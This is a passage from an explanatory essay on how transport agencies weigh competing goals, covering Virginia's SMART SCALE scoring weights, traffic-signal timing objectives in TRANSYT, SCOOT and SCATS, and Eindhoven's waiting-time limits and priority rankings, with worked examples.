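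In swing weighting, people tend to answer from a general sense of how much safety or congestion matters, and they adjust their weights too little when the range of possible outcomes changes. They also tend to give a goal more total weight when someone splits it into several measures. Some of Virginia's measures also have no natural unit. Staff score access to different forms of transport partly with a checklist, and few people could say how many hours of delay the top score is worth.

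In a competition for grants, the board sets the weights before applications arrive, so it cannot know the best result on each measure. If it waited, members would know which projects each percentage favoured. It could avoid both problems by fixing the scale in advance, for example by awarding 100 points for every 20,000 person-hours saved, even if an exceptional project scored more than 100. The exchange rates between measures would stay the same from round to round, and board members would have to defend them openly.

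### The fight over ten percentage points

The Commonwealth Transportation Board's staff first described the weights in words. Board slides from January 2015 listed congestion as "High" in the largest urban areas, safety and accessibility as "Medium", and the remaining factors as "Low". By March the staff had turned these ratings into percentages, with congestion at 35%.

The Northern Virginia Transportation Alliance, an advocacy group with strong ties to the construction industry, wanted congestion to have a 60% weight. The group's *It's the Weight that Matters Most* (2015) argued that the bill was originally meant to direct more state money to Northern Virginia's traffic, and that each factor legislators added would leave fewer points for congestion. According to Sundquist's *Virginia adopts multimodal, competitive project scoring process*, Greater Greater Washington, a blog that favours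 compact development, argued for a lower weight.

The state transport department then suggested a 45% weight for congestion, according to a news report from shortly before the vote, republished in the Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Transportation overhaul*. The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *Policy and Guidelines for Implementation of a Project Prioritization Process* (2015) records that the board adopted the policy unanimously on 17 June. Attempts to reduce the congestion weight had failed, but the Northern Virginia Transportation Alliance still complained in *Have politics really been taken out of transportation?* (2015) that the legislature had meant congestion to be the primary consideration. The next year, two Republican legislators proposed giving congestion twice the weight of all other factors combined in Northern Virginia, or 67%. Their bill died in committee, according to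 LegiScan's *VA HB716* (2016).

The congestion weight affected the bridge's benefit score much less than the departure of a competing project did. Raising the weight from 35% to 45% added 2.4 points in the first round, and the Alliance's 60% would have added another 3.6, while the departure of the I-66 project added 34. Some participants had seen part of the problem. The Commonwealth Transportation Board's March 2015 slides record a request for clarity about the measures before anyone chose the weights. Sundquist noted that the scoring methods seemed to cause less concern than the weights, even though the methods determined such things as whether a new bus service could earn points for reducing congestion.

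### When land use took over

A factor can also have much more influence than its percentage suggests. In 2023 staff told the Commonwealth Transportation Board that land use, which then had its own percentage, was "driving a one-factor majority". Project 2 shows how this can happen. Its land use value is 73.2, while none of its other values exceeds 4.1. If land use were an ordinary factor weighted at only 10%, it would add 7.3 points, compared with 1.33 for the other five factors together.

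A factor's influence on the ranking depends on how widely projects' values for it vary. If one enormous project leaves most others with congestion values near 1, even a 45% weight on congestion barely separates them. If their land use values range from 0 to 70, land use would largely determine their order, even at a much lower weight.

Staff proposed turning land use into a multiplier, but in December 2023 the board voted to drop land use from the formula. WYDaily's *Virginia Transportation Board Votes Against Proposal to Lower Application Cap* (2023) reports that one member, Mark Merrill, feared a multiplier could lift a project past others that did much better on everything else. Shep Miller, the state's transportation secretary and the board's chair, warned that removing land use could break state law. Frederick Stant, who represented Hampton Roads, disagreed with that reading of the law.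 DCist's *Virginia transportation board approves project funding changes* reports that the president of the Northern Virginia Transportation Alliance thought land use had counted for too much but still opposed removing it completely.

The board reversed itself six weeks later and adopted the multiplier. The multiplier limits the influence of land use, since it can at most double a score and adds nothing to a project with no other benefits. Land use still supplies 42% of Project 2's final benefit, although the table in the Office of Intermodal Planning and Investment's *How It Works* lists its weight as "0 percent (multiplier)".

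### The 2026 review

The board reviewed the process again this spring and kept the weights unchanged. Schewel told members that scores were only the third most important influence on which projects get funded, after the amount of money available and local governments' choice of projects to submit. In Round 6, local governments and agencies submitted 270 applications for about $8.2 billion, and the board approved 53, according to VACo's *SMART SCALE Projects Approved*, a summary by the state's association of counties. Funding may shrink further. In October 2026 the board was considering moving construction money to fill a $1.7 billion gap in highway maintenance, according to NVTC's *SMART SCALE funding in danger; Arlington promotes trail safety* (2026).

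Most of the review concerned eligibility and the order of funding. Staff currently allocate district money before statewide money. At the board's request, they reran Round 6 with the order reversed and every score unchanged. About a dozen projects gained funding and five lost it. The Fredericksburg district went from four funded projects to nine, while the Richmond district's total fell from $339 million to $230 million. About 95% of applications had the same result in every version staff tested, but that figure includes the many that were never funded.

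In a second presentation in April, *SMART SCALE* (2026), Schewel advised the board to wait until January 2027 to decide on the order, when staff can show it two lists based on the next round's scores. She gave this advice because the effect varies from round to round, with no consistent pattern. But members will then know exactly which projects each order favours, so they will in effect be choosing between two lists of winning projects.

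The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *Adoption of SMART SCALE Policy and Approval of Innovative Intersections* (2026) lets projects with certain newer junction designs compete for the statewide money and keeps the rest of the policy. Without needing a new vote, staff also widened the main economic development measure. In Round 6 this measure mostly favoured projects near large undeveloped sites, but it will now also count places such as half-empty office buildings and industrial parks. It makes up 60% of the economic development factor, or 18% of the total weight in rural areas.

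The board also doesn't have to fund the highest-scoring projects, but a member who wants to change the staff's list must give a reason and win a majority vote.

### Scoring some projects twice

In Virginia, staff randomly choose at least 10% of applications for a blind second scoring, or at least 27 in a round of 270. They do this to check whether analysts make consistent assumptions and apply the methods in the same way.

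The blind check is a sensible test of the measurements, but two analysts who follow the same flawed method will make the same mistake. Random selection is also poorly suited to a scale that depends on the best result. If analysts overstate the top project's reduction in delay by 25%, every other project's value on that measure falls by a fifth. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing that project. Also repeating the analysis for the top project on each measure would add at most 14 applications.

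Outsiders can check the arithmetic. The state publishes a scorecard for each project, and the Office of Intermodal Planning and Investment's *How to Read a Scorecard* explains how to calculate the final score from the measured values. A county that objects to the weights can use the scorecards to work out how its project would have ranked with different ones.

### A weight that cannot tell projects apart

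The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) also uses percentage weights to rate applications for its main construction grants. Six criteria, including cost-effectiveness, land use and environmental benefits, together make up half of a project's overall rating. They are weighted equally, so each counts for about 8.3% of the overall rating. The FTA compares projects with fixed thresholds, so a project's rating doesn't depend on which other projects apply.

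When the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) dropped the social cost of carbon in November 2025, it kept its environmental criterion but changed what the criterion measures. The earlier method estimated how much driving a project would replace. The FTA's *Notice of Availability of Final Policy Guidance for the Capital Investment Grants* (2025) now gives a "High" rating to any large new project located at least partly in an area that fails, or used to fail, federal standards for one of four air pollutants. Projects elsewhere get "Medium". The criterion can still separate projects in different cities, but a rail line that replaces 50,000 car trips a day gets the same environmental rating as one in the same city that replaces 500.

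About half of the 16 commenters supported the change, many because the old calculation was complicated and needed a lot of data. One opponent argued that the law requires a comprehensive review and that the new method involves no "real analytical work". The agency replied that public transport reduces driving, and that cutting pollution does the most good where the air is worst. The second point is a good reason to give each tonne of pollution more weight in a polluted city, but the rating leaves out how many tonnes a project would cut.

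In a smaller change in the same notice, the FTA stopped counting urgent care centres among the essential services near stations, because another department had discontinued the data. One commenter pointed out that the average station would now have fewer counted services and asked the agency to lower the thresholds to match. The agency declined, partly because access to essential services makes up only 1.67% of the overall rating. The percentage stayed the same, but a project now needs more services of other kinds to earn the same rating.

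## What a traffic signal is told to minimise

A traffic engineer who times a signal makes a smaller version of the choice Virginia's board makes, because the same few seconds of green can go to one group of travellers or another. With a program such as TRANSYT, the outcome depends on how many seconds of waiting each stop counts as, and on whose waiting is counted.

### Cycle, split and offset

A cycle is one full round of greens and reds, and it typically lasts 40 to 120 seconds. Streams of traffic that cross each other can't safely move together, so a second of green for the main road is usually a second of red for the side street. The split is how the engineer divides the green time between the streams.

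At each change, the junction needs a few seconds to clear. This lost time is much the same in a short cycle as in a long one, so longer cycles let more vehicles through per hour. They also make people wait longer. If the cycle lasts C seconds and a stream has red for r of them, the average wait for someone arriving at a random moment is:

average wait = r² / (2C)

A share r/C of people arrive on red, and on average they wait for half of it.

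The offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If two junctions are 300 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, an offset of about 22 seconds lets a group of cars through both without stopping. The same offset may work badly for traffic in the other direction. *TAL 7/99* (1999), a British government leaflet, points out that coordinating a whole network of conflicting routes is much harder than coordinating one route. Engineers therefore use software.

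### The price of a delay and the price of a stop

TRANSYT, the timing program from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), dates from 1967. In its first large trial, in Glasgow, it cut the average travel time through the city's signals by 16%, according to the *TRANSYT 13 User Guide* by Binning, Burtenshaw and Crabtree (2008). The program adds up the cost of delay and stops on every approach to every junction:

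PI = Σ (p × aᵢ × dᵢ + q × bᵢ × sᵢ)

The program minimises PI, the performance index. For approach i, d is the total delay in vehicle-hours and s is the number of stops. The prices p, for an hour's delay, and q, for a stop, apply to the whole network. The engineer can use the multipliers a and b to count delays or stops on a particular approach more heavily; otherwise both equal 1.

The two prices make one stop count as much as K seconds of delay, where K = 3,600 × q/p. The sum counts vehicles in passenger car units, and a bus typically counts as about two cars because of the road space it takes up. The number of passengers on the bus makes no difference unless the engineer gives buses extra weight.

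TRL supplies default prices for delays and stops, and many users seem to keep them. A TRANSYT run in Birmingham City Council's *Peddimore Access Modelling Final Report* (2014) prices an hour's delay at £14.20 and 100 stops at £2.60. The same two numbers appear in an Irish run published by South Dublin County Council, in a column labelled in pence, although Ireland uses the euro. These numbers are almost certainly the defaults, which date from 2003 according to TRL's *Current values of stops and delays*. That page also gives newer British values for 2012.

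Some agencies replace the defaults. The *Traffic Modelling Guidelines* (2014) of South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport specify the prices modellers should enter, based on figures that the neighbouring state of New South Wales publishes for economic appraisal.

| Prices | Delay, per car unit-hour | 100 stops | Delay, per pedestrian-hour | One stop counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
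| Birmingham City Council, 2014 run | £14.20 | £2.60 | £14.20 | 6.6 seconds |
| TRL, values for 2012 | £14.61 | £2.00 | Not given | 4.9 seconds |
| South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, 2014 | A$43.93 | A$7.72 | A$14.51 | 6.3 seconds |

An engineer who adopts TRL's newer prices therefore cuts the weight on a stop by a quarter, perhaps without noticing.

At the British prices used in the Birmingham run, an hour of a pedestrian's time costs the same as an hour of a car's. At the South Australian prices, the car's hour costs three times as much as the pedestrian's, partly because it includes the time of everyone in the car, at A$25.87. The other A$18.06 is the cost of running a car for an hour at 60 km/h. This is an odd charge for delay, because a car waiting at a red light isn't moving and stops are priced separately.

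The department gives modellers less freedom with the multipliers. They must compare designs without weighting and normally recommend the one with the lowest index. They may favour main roads to improve coordination only when they fine-tune the timings. They can also add a penalty for long queues, usually about ten times the ordinary cost of delay, but must remove it before comparing designs. The department warns that the design with the lowest index may still leave excessive queues on side roads.

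### Stops as a stand-in for fuel

A car burns extra fuel when it speeds up again after a stop, so an engineer can use the weight on stops to save fuel and cut emissions. In Britain, congestion at signals wasted between 500 million and 1 billion litres of fuel a year, according to the *Esso Energy Award Lecture, 1982*.

Alshayeb, Stevanovic and Park (2021), in *Field-Based Prediction Models for Stop Penalty in Traffic Signal Timing Optimization*, calculate the weight as:

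K = fuel burned while braking and speeding up / fuel burned per second while idling

If a stop takes 22.5 grams of fuel and an idling engine burns 0.3 grams a second, K is 75 seconds. Timing programs often use a much lower figure, such as 10. Two early studies put K at around 60 for ordinary traffic, and one of them estimated 104 for heavy vehicles.

Alshayeb and colleagues used recordings from 177 vehicle models driven for 41,385 miles on urban roads in Michigan. They found that K ranges from about 15 seconds to 350, depending on the speed a driver returns to after the stop. Their formula probably overstates K, because it counts all the fuel burned while braking and speeding up, including what the car would have used to cover the same distance without stopping. This may also explain why they found, to their surprise, that harder acceleration lowers K, since a driver who accelerates harder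 needs less time and distance to get back up to speed, and the formula then counts a shorter stretch of driving.

A K of 10 seconds, the weight on a stop, is too low for an engineer who wants to minimise fuel, but a K of 75 gives drivers' time no value beyond the fuel they burn while waiting. The 22.5 grams of petrol used by a stop produce about 70 grams of carbon dioxide, which cost 1.7 cents at the 2024 federal price of $241 a tonne. At the federal value of time, an average car's delay costs 0.9 cents a second. Pricing the carbon would therefore add less than two seconds to K, far too little to justify setting it at 75.

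Field evidence also suggests moderate gains. In *Coordinating traffic signals to reduce fuel consumption*, Robertson and colleagues (1980) used TRANSYT to time 91 signals in central Glasgow to minimise fuel use instead of delay. This saved about 3% more fuel, as the program had predicted. According to Alshayeb and colleagues, Robertson's team also showed that a K of 20 could save fuel without adding much delay.

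### One junction, counted three ways

Suppose a junction has a 90-second signal cycle. Clearance takes 10 seconds, leaving 80 seconds of green to divide between the main road and the side street. In each cycle, 30 cars with one person each arrive on the main road, and one bus carrying 40 people arrives on the side street. Another 30 people arrive on foot and need at least 15 seconds to cross the main road, which they can do while the side street has green. The main road has four lanes, so its cars need about 15 seconds to get through.

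The main road's red lasts as long as the side street's green plus 10 seconds, and the reverse is also true. The two reds therefore always add up to 100 seconds. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers counted on the main road and the side street, the total wait is:

total wait = (n₁r₁² + n₂r₂²) / 180

This is lowest when n₁r₁ = n₂r₂, or r₁ = 100 × n₂/(n₁ + n₂).

Counting vehicles puts 30 cars against one bus, and the formula gives the main road only 3 seconds of red. The pedestrians' minimum prevents this, so the side street gets 15 seconds of green. Counting people in vehicles puts 30 against 40, and counting everyone puts 30 against 70:

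| Unit counted | Main road green | Side street green | Average wait, drivers | Average wait, bus passengers and pedestrians | Total wait per cycle, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 65 s | 15 s | 3 s | 31 s | 38 person-minutes |
| People in vehicles | 33 s | 47 s | 18 s | 10 s | 21 person-minutes |
| All people | 20 s | 60 s | 27 s | 5 s | 19 person-minutes |

The calculation leaves out the time a queue takes to start moving. Including it would raise the drivers' delay by about a fifth and give the main road four or five more seconds in the last two rows.

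Most of the improvement comes from counting the bus passengers. Pedestrians add little here because they cross at the same time as the bus. If they were crossing the side street instead, they would walk during the main road's green, and counting them would help the drivers by lengthening that green from 33 seconds to 50.

The prices in the settings file can have a similar effect. If stops are ignored and the bus counts as two cars, the side street would get 42 seconds of green under the prices in the Birmingham run and 18 seconds under the South Australian prices. Without the A$18.06 for running a car at 60 km/h, the South Australian figure would be 29 seconds. These figures assume that the modeller includes the pedestrians. Otherwise, the side street gets its 15-second minimum under either set of prices.

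### What SCOOT and SCATS aim for

TRANSYT works out fixed timings in advance from average traffic. Adaptive systems adjust the signals continually, using detectors in the road. In SCOOT, another TRL system, separate routines set the split, the offset and the cycle, and each has its own aim. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981), in *SCOOT*, describe the original version:

- **Split.** A few seconds before each change of lights, SCOOT moves the change slightly earlier or later if this lowers the highest degree of saturation at the junction. The degree of saturation is an approach's traffic as a share of the most that could get through.
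- **Offset.** Once a cycle, SCOOT looks for a small shift that would shorten the queues on neighbouring streets. Engineers can add weights for stops and congestion.
- **Cycle.** SCOOT lengthens or shortens the cycle to keep the busiest junction in an area at about 90% saturation.

The split rule doesn't weight one group against another, and the number of people on a bus doesn't affect it. At the invented junction, it would give the side street the 15-second minimum, just as counting vehicles does. The cars would then use 23% of the main road's capacity, and any extra green for the bus would raise that figure.

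SCOOT might still do better for pedestrians by changing the cycle. All signals in an area share one cycle length, but SCOOT can run a quiet junction at half of it. With a 45-second cycle, 20 seconds of green for the main road and 15 for the side street, drivers would wait 7 seconds on average and everyone else 10. Total waiting time would fall to 15 person-minutes per 90 seconds, less than with any split in the table. The main drawback compared with counting vehicles is that 56% of drivers would meet a red light instead of 28%.

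Engineers can allow or forbid this half-length cycle. They also draw each area's boundaries, set the minimum and maximum cycle lengths, and decide which of the three routines run at each junction. At the invented junction, whether engineers allow the half-length cycle would matter more than whether they count only people in vehicles or everyone.

In trials covering 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues found that SCOOT reduced vehicle delay by about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed timings. They measured this mainly by driving instrumented cars along set routes, which cannot show whether pedestrians gained or lost. ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* reports a similar 12.84% cut in delay across 600 London junctions, but only a 4.6% cut in stops.

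SCATS belongs to the Australian state of New South Wales. A regional computer sets targets for the cycle, splits and offsets, while the controller at each junction can end a green early or skip a stage that nobody has requested, according to Wikipedia's *Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System*. Engineers usually describe its aim as keeping competing approaches about equally saturated, which resembles SCOOT's split rule. Transport for NSW's *Move Smarter* describes SCATS more broadly, as a "highly configurable" system that saves time and money and reduces emissions.

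That configuration can bring TRANSYT's weights into SCATS. In South Australia, consultants use TRANSYT to recommend offsets and the order of the stages, and the department enters these into SCATS. It doesn't use the consultants' splits, because SCATS calculates splits from live traffic. The weight a consultant's model gives to stops can therefore affect how often drivers meet a red light, even though the signals are adaptive.

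### Safety rules outside the index

Neither a TRANSYT index nor SCOOT's saturation rule includes the cost of crashes. Engineers instead set safety rules that the software cannot break. The Flemish road agency, Agentschap Wegen en Verkeer, runs about 1,750 signal junctions, and its *Handboek Ontwerp verkeerslichtenregelingen 2026* (2026) sets out the design process. Designers first list which traffic streams conflict. They then calculate the gap between one green and the next from the length of the yellow, the time the last vehicle needs to clear the junction and the time the next one needs to reach the same spot.

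Even these rules contain judgements about whom to protect. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second crosses a 12-metre road in 10 seconds, but someone walking at 0.8 metres a second needs 15. A designer who assumes the faster speed gives drivers five more seconds per cycle and leaves slower walkers in the road when the crossing time runs out.

The largest tradeoff concerns conflicts that the rules allow. At many junctions, drivers may turn across a crossing while pedestrians have green, provided they give way. A separate stage for pedestrians removes this danger but takes time from everyone else. At the invented junction, a stage with 15 seconds for crossing and 5 for clearance would cut the green for vehicles from 80 seconds to 60 and their capacity by a quarter.

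Suppose the separate stage delays 10,000 people in cars by seven seconds each per day, or about 7,100 hours a year. At the US exchange rate of 628,000 hours per death, it would be worthwhile if it prevented one death every 88 years, or one serious injury every nine years. No engineer could detect so small a change in risk from one junction's crash record, so there is good reason to decide such cases by a general rule. The Flemish handbook does this by forbidding some conflicts outright and giving designers a framework for weighing the rest. New South Wales began a programme in 2015 to remove such conflicts at its signals, according to Wikipedia's *Traffic signal operation in New South Wales*.

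### Who decides how much a pedestrian's wait counts

Engineers can now include pedestrians in the calculation. TRL's *TRANSYT 17.0 2025 Specification Sheet* (2025) lists timings that favour buses, trams or cyclists, and a measure of pedestrian delay that allows for people who walk on red. According to TRL Software, that delay model came out of a 2012 research project for Transport for London. It should predict waits more accurately, but if many people get tired of waiting and cross through gaps in the traffic, the modelled delay falls, so an earlier green man appears to save less time.

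The effect on drivers depends on whether the junction has spare green time. In a simulation with ten runs of the morning peak, adjusting SCOOT for cyclists cut their delays and stops substantially without significantly harming other traffic, according to slides from Interreg North-West Europe, an EU funding programme. Helping pedestrians may delay drivers more, because cyclists often share a green with cars, while pedestrians may need crossing time that holds up traffic. Transport for NSW tells SCATS users that pedestrian priority may increase drivers' delays, and that in complex networks "finding a balance is best achieved by trial and error". An engineer who works this way decides how much driver delay to accept in return for helping pedestrians, but never writes that tradeoff down.

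London has reversed the default at some crossings. Under a scheme called Green Man Authority, pedestrians have a green signal until a vehicle approaches. Transport for London chose sites with many pedestrians and little traffic, according to 2018 slides published by JCT Consultancy. The change delays drivers least at such sites. The slides also describe a version of SCOOT, then used at seven locations, that extends the green man when large crowds need to cross. Another London technique helps buses by cancelling a pedestrian's request if the person has already crossed.

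A signal engineer or a consultant usually chooses these settings. FHWA notes that engineers learn timing methods, some of which have no stated objective. One method might minimise delay while another minimises fuel use or gets the most vehicles through, so an engineer can choose an objective just by using a familiar method.

A city government may have little say over its traffic signals. In Sydney, the state transport agency runs them, and in January 2018 it cut the cycle in part of the city centre from 110 seconds to 90. For a pedestrian with a 10-second green man, this would cut the average wait from 45 seconds to 36. By July 2023, crossings in the city centre also gave pedestrians a green man without a button press from 6 am to 10 pm. The agency left the automatic green man off along part of the light rail route, because trams have priority there. In November 2018 the Lord Mayor asked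 the state's roads minister to extend the 90-second cycle to more of the city, and the minister declined to comment.

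## Limits and priority orders used instead of weights

An engineer who balances pedestrians against drivers by trial and error leaves no record of how much weight each received. A city can give its engineers firmer instructions without stating weights. The Dutch city of Eindhoven does this in its 2024 traffic light policy, which sets a longest acceptable wait for everybody, shorter target waits for the road users it wants to favour, and a ranking of those road users for junctions that cannot meet every target.

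### Floors and targets

A maximum waiting time sets a minimum quality of service. Gemeente Eindhoven sets the maximum at 80 seconds for pedestrians and cyclists inside the ring road, and at 110 seconds for drivers there and for everyone at other junctions. The limit applies however few people are waiting, which protects small groups. Without such a limit, a program that minimises total delay can keep one pedestrian waiting for minutes beside a busy road, because the drivers' combined time outweighs that of one person.

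The two numbers probably come from signal cycle lengths. The city aims for cycles under 90 seconds at ordinary junctions inside the ring and no more than 120 seconds elsewhere. A pedestrian who gets 10 seconds of green waits at most 80 seconds in a 90-second cycle and 110 seconds in a 120-second one. If so, the limits reflect what signals could already deliver, and nobody had to judge how long a person should wait at a red light. Other Dutch standards are stricter. Gemeente Groningen starts from a maximum wait of 40 seconds in notes on cycling problems. At junctions without signals, the national design manual treats an average wait of more than 30 seconds as unacceptable, according to *Waarom we VRIs kwijt willen* (2023) by the Dutch cyclists' union, Fietsersbond.

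Eindhoven's policy is also inconsistent about pedestrians. The general table of limits sets their maximum wait at 80 seconds inside the ring, but the pedestrian table sets it at 110 seconds everywhere. An engineer using the pedestrian table could keep people in the city centre waiting 30 seconds longer than one using the general table.

The targets are shorter, and they apply to average waits:

| Road user | Target | Whose wait counts |
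|---|---|---|
| Fast buses on high-quality lines | 10 s | Every bus |
| City buses running late | 10 s | Every late bus |
| Cars going straight ahead on the ring | 20 s | Every car |
| Cars going straight ahead on main roads outside the ring | 30 s | Every car |
| Cars going straight ahead on main roads inside the ring | 45 s | Every car |
| Cyclists on main cycle routes | 40 s | The first to arrive |
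| Pedestrians in the centre, on walking routes inside the ring and at large shopping areas | 40 s | The first to arrive |

Only the maximum wait applies to everyone else. At crossings near care homes, the city wants people to be able to cross safely in one go, but it sets no target for how long they wait to cross.

The target wait for drivers more than doubles when they leave the ring for the centre, which fits the city's wish to move car traffic outwards. Officials in the region also see signals as a way to influence how and where people travel. Brainport Bereikbaar's *Unique research into smart traffic lights* (2023) describes them as "buttons" for encouraging certain kinds of transport in the right places. This is a reason to set targets by policy and not from traffic counts alone, because a formula that minimises delay for today's travellers will favour those who already use the route,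 in many places mainly drivers.

### A different ranking for each part of the city

Engineers turn to these lists only at junctions that cannot meet all their targets:

| Rank | Inside the ring | On the ring | Outside the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency vehicles | Emergency vehicles | Emergency vehicles |
| 2 | Fast buses | Cars going straight ahead on the ring | Fast buses |
| 3 | Pedestrians in the centre and on walking routes | Fast buses | Pedestrians at two shopping areas |
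| 4 | Cyclists on main routes | Cyclists on main routes | Cyclists on main routes |
| 5 | City buses | City buses | Cars on main roads and park-and-ride traffic |
| 6 | Lorries serving building sites | Cars on main roads outside the ring | City buses |
| 7 | Cars on main roads | Cars on main roads inside the ring | Lorries serving building sites |
| 8 | | Lorries serving building sites | |

The parent mobility policy, Gemeente Eindhoven's *Actualisatie Eindhoven op Weg 2022* (2022), sets the city's general priority order as pedestrians, cyclists, public transport and then cars, with an exception for cars on the ring and on main roads outside it. None of the three lists follows the general order exactly. The list for the ring leaves out pedestrians, so the 110-second maximum is their only protection there.

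Inside the ring, the mobility policy's exception for cars doesn't apply, yet fast buses still rank above pedestrians. Gemeente Eindhoven explains in a footnote that buses would be much slower if they ranked below pedestrians and cyclists, who hardly notice when a bus goes first because one doesn't arrive in every signal cycle.

The argument is sensible, but it compares a small loss for one group with a large gain for another, which a ranking cannot express, so the city had to move the buses up the list to get the result it wanted. The argument also depends on the timetable. A bus every ten minutes affects about one 90-second cycle in seven. The buses would still rank second on a street where several lines meet and a bus arrives every 90 seconds, affecting nearly every cycle.

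Legal limits on air pollution override Eindhoven's priority lists. If the city breached those limits, it might have to change its signals. The city notes that cars pollute most when they stand still, brake or speed up, so such a change could help drivers at the expense of people who rank above them. In its last check, in November 2021, the city met all the standards and did not need to do anything more.

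An appendix gives the ranking for each junction, so residents can look up who has priority at their local traffic lights. The province of South Holland, by contrast, has not published its priority framework.

### One cyclist or fifty

The targets for drivers and cyclists are not comparable because the city measures their waits differently. Detectors in the road register each car, so engineers can calculate the average wait. Current sensors cannot count cyclists or pedestrians reliably, so engineers record only how long the first person waits, and the result is the same whether one cyclist is waiting or fifty.

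This makes the 40-second target stricter on busy routes than on quiet ones, although nobody seems to have planned it. On a busy route, someone usually arrives just after the light turns red and waits for nearly the whole red, so an average of 40 seconds allows a red of little more than 40 seconds. On a quiet route, the only cyclist arrives at a random moment and waits for half the red on average, so the same target allows a red of 80 seconds.

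The measurement fails when a queue is too long to clear in one green phase. Fietsersbond's *Ventiel 199* (2025) describes a meeting of the local cyclists' union in October 2025 at which Bas Braakman, the city's adviser on cycling policy, discussed the problem. Eindhoven's roughly 180 sets of signals can adjust the green phase to the number of waiting cars, but they may not detect a queue of cyclists. Privacy law rules out using cameras to detect cyclists. The city hopes to use true averages for everyone once it has better sensors.

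### When the city lets a limit go

When a junction misses a maximum or a target, engineers can change the signal program, alter the layout slightly, or make up for the delay at another junction on the route. If these measures fail, they can apply the ranking or rebuild the junction. But if they conclude the benefits don't justify the cost, Gemeente Eindhoven allows them to lower the targets or leave everything as it is, even where people wait longer than the maximum.

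The city can therefore set aside the 80-second floor when the construction needed to meet it costs too much. At this last step, an official has to judge whether a new lane is worth the money, because the policy gives no rate for comparing euros with seconds of waiting. The policy also lets engineers exceed the drivers' maximum "to a limited extent" to help pedestrians and cyclists, but it doesn't define that extent.

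It is unclear whether any elected body approved these rules. The city council adopted the previous traffic light policy in 2009. The 2024 document is marked as final but describes the council's role only in the 2009 policy. DTV Consultants finished a first version in October 2022, changed some target waiting times in a second, and revised the pedestrian network in a third to fit a master plan.

The municipal executive had asked for the mobility update that contains the general order, so local politicians were involved in the broad principle of putting pedestrians first. They may never have voted on the lists that depart from it.

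### The price of ten seconds

A limit has an implied price whenever it forces an engineer to do something that he or she would not otherwise have done. The price is what it costs to tighten the limit a little:

implied price = extra delay to others / seconds taken off the limit

Suppose 100 pedestrians an hour cross a main road that carries 600 cars an hour in each direction, with one person in each car. In each 90-second cycle, pedestrians have a green light for 10 seconds, and clearing the crossing and the road takes another 10, so drivers have a red light for 20 seconds. A pedestrian waits at most 80 seconds, which is Eindhoven's limit inside the ring.

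Average waits again follow from r²/(2C), where r is the length of the red light and C the length of the full signal cycle. Drivers also wait for the queue ahead to move off, which takes about 2 seconds per car according to Fietsersbond. With 600 cars an hour in each lane, this raises their average wait by half.

Now the city cuts the limit to 70 seconds. The engineer can shorten the whole cycle by 10 seconds or keep the cycle and give pedestrians 10 more seconds of green:

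| | Longest wait, pedestrians | Total wait per hour, drivers | Total wait per hour, pedestrians | Driver-minutes lost per pedestrian-minute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present settings | 80 s | 67 min | 59 min | |
| Shorter cycle | 70 s | 75 min | 51 min | 1.0 |
| Longer pedestrian green | 70 s | 150 min | 45 min | 6.0 |

With the shorter cycle, the tighter limit adds about 8 minutes an hour to drivers' total delay. With the longer green, it adds 83 minutes, or 8.3 minutes for each second taken off the limit. Using a longer green to take off another 10 seconds would add 117 minutes more, so each second adds more delay as the limit tightens. If the crossing already ran on a 60-second cycle, pedestrians would never wait more than 50 seconds, and a limit of 70 or 80 seconds would add no delay for drivers.

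The shorter cycle is clearly better, but it isn't always possible. Signals in a green wave must stay synchronised, so one junction cannot shorten its cycle alone. In March 2023, Gemeente Arnhem switched off a green wave on part of its centre ring because it made cyclists and pedestrians wait longer. The signals there now respond separately to their own traffic. If Arnhem measured everyone's delay before and after, it could work out how much delay the change had caused.

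Under US federal values of time, an hour of waiting on foot counts as much as two hours in a car. By that standard, the shorter cycle is worthwhile, but the longer green is worthwhile only where at least 300 pedestrians an hour use the crossing. Where the cycle is fixed, drivers lose 12 minutes for each minute pedestrians save at a crossing with 50 pedestrians an hour, and 1.5 minutes at a crossing with 400. Yet a 70-second limit applies at every crossing.

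This is inconsistent as a way of reducing total waiting time, but a maximum wait also ensures that nobody waits very long. Someone who has stood at a red light for 80 seconds is more likely to lose patience and walk into traffic than someone who has waited 20. A city that wants to prevent this can reasonably accept a worse tradeoff at a quiet crossing, though it should know how much worse.

A signal engineer had told the cyclists at the Eindhoven meeting about sensors that give cyclists green more often in bad weather. Fietsersbond supports the idea, but argues that if a city can do this in the rain, it can also do it on dry days. The spare green time would be much the same. A city that did this only in the rain would implicitly be putting a higher value on cyclists' time in wet weather. That seems fair, but the cyclists are right that it would be a choice and not a technical necessity.

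### When a ranking gives absurd results

Under a strict ranking, any gain for the higher-ranked group outweighs any loss for the lower-ranked one. If a city ranked pedestrians above drivers and had no targets, engineers would have to keep lengthening the pedestrian green until cars had almost no green time, even as each extension saved pedestrians less time.

Targets prevent this by limiting what a high-ranking group can claim. Once the average wait for Eindhoven's pedestrians is down to 40 seconds, they can't claim a 30-second wait at the expense of drivers who are still waiting longer than the target for cars. The maximum waits also limit how much the lowest-ranking groups can lose.

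But targets don't remove the problem completely. Suppose that taking a junction inside the ring out of a green wave would cut the average wait for pedestrians from 41 seconds to 40, and raise it for drivers from 40 seconds to 65. This would bring pedestrians within their target but put drivers outside theirs. Because pedestrians rank higher, the change counts as an improvement under the list. If the junction serves 100 pedestrians and 800 drivers an hour, then each hour the pedestrians save less than two minutes in total and the drivers lose more than five and a half hours.

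Targets can also make a large improvement count for nothing. If the target is a 40-second wait, cutting cyclists' waits from 41 seconds to 40 meets it, but cutting them from 60 to 45 does not, even though that helps cyclists far more. Engineers could avoid this problem by adding a penalty for every second above the target, but they would then have to choose a penalty for each group, and those penalties would be tradeoff weights.

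An engineer in Eindhoven would probably refuse to delay 800 drivers to gain one second. The policy allows the refusal because the city can accept a missed target when the consequences of meeting it outweigh the benefit. The ranking gives sensible results because people can overrule it. Software that applied the ranking literally would need a rule for these cases.

### Refusing to trade deaths for time

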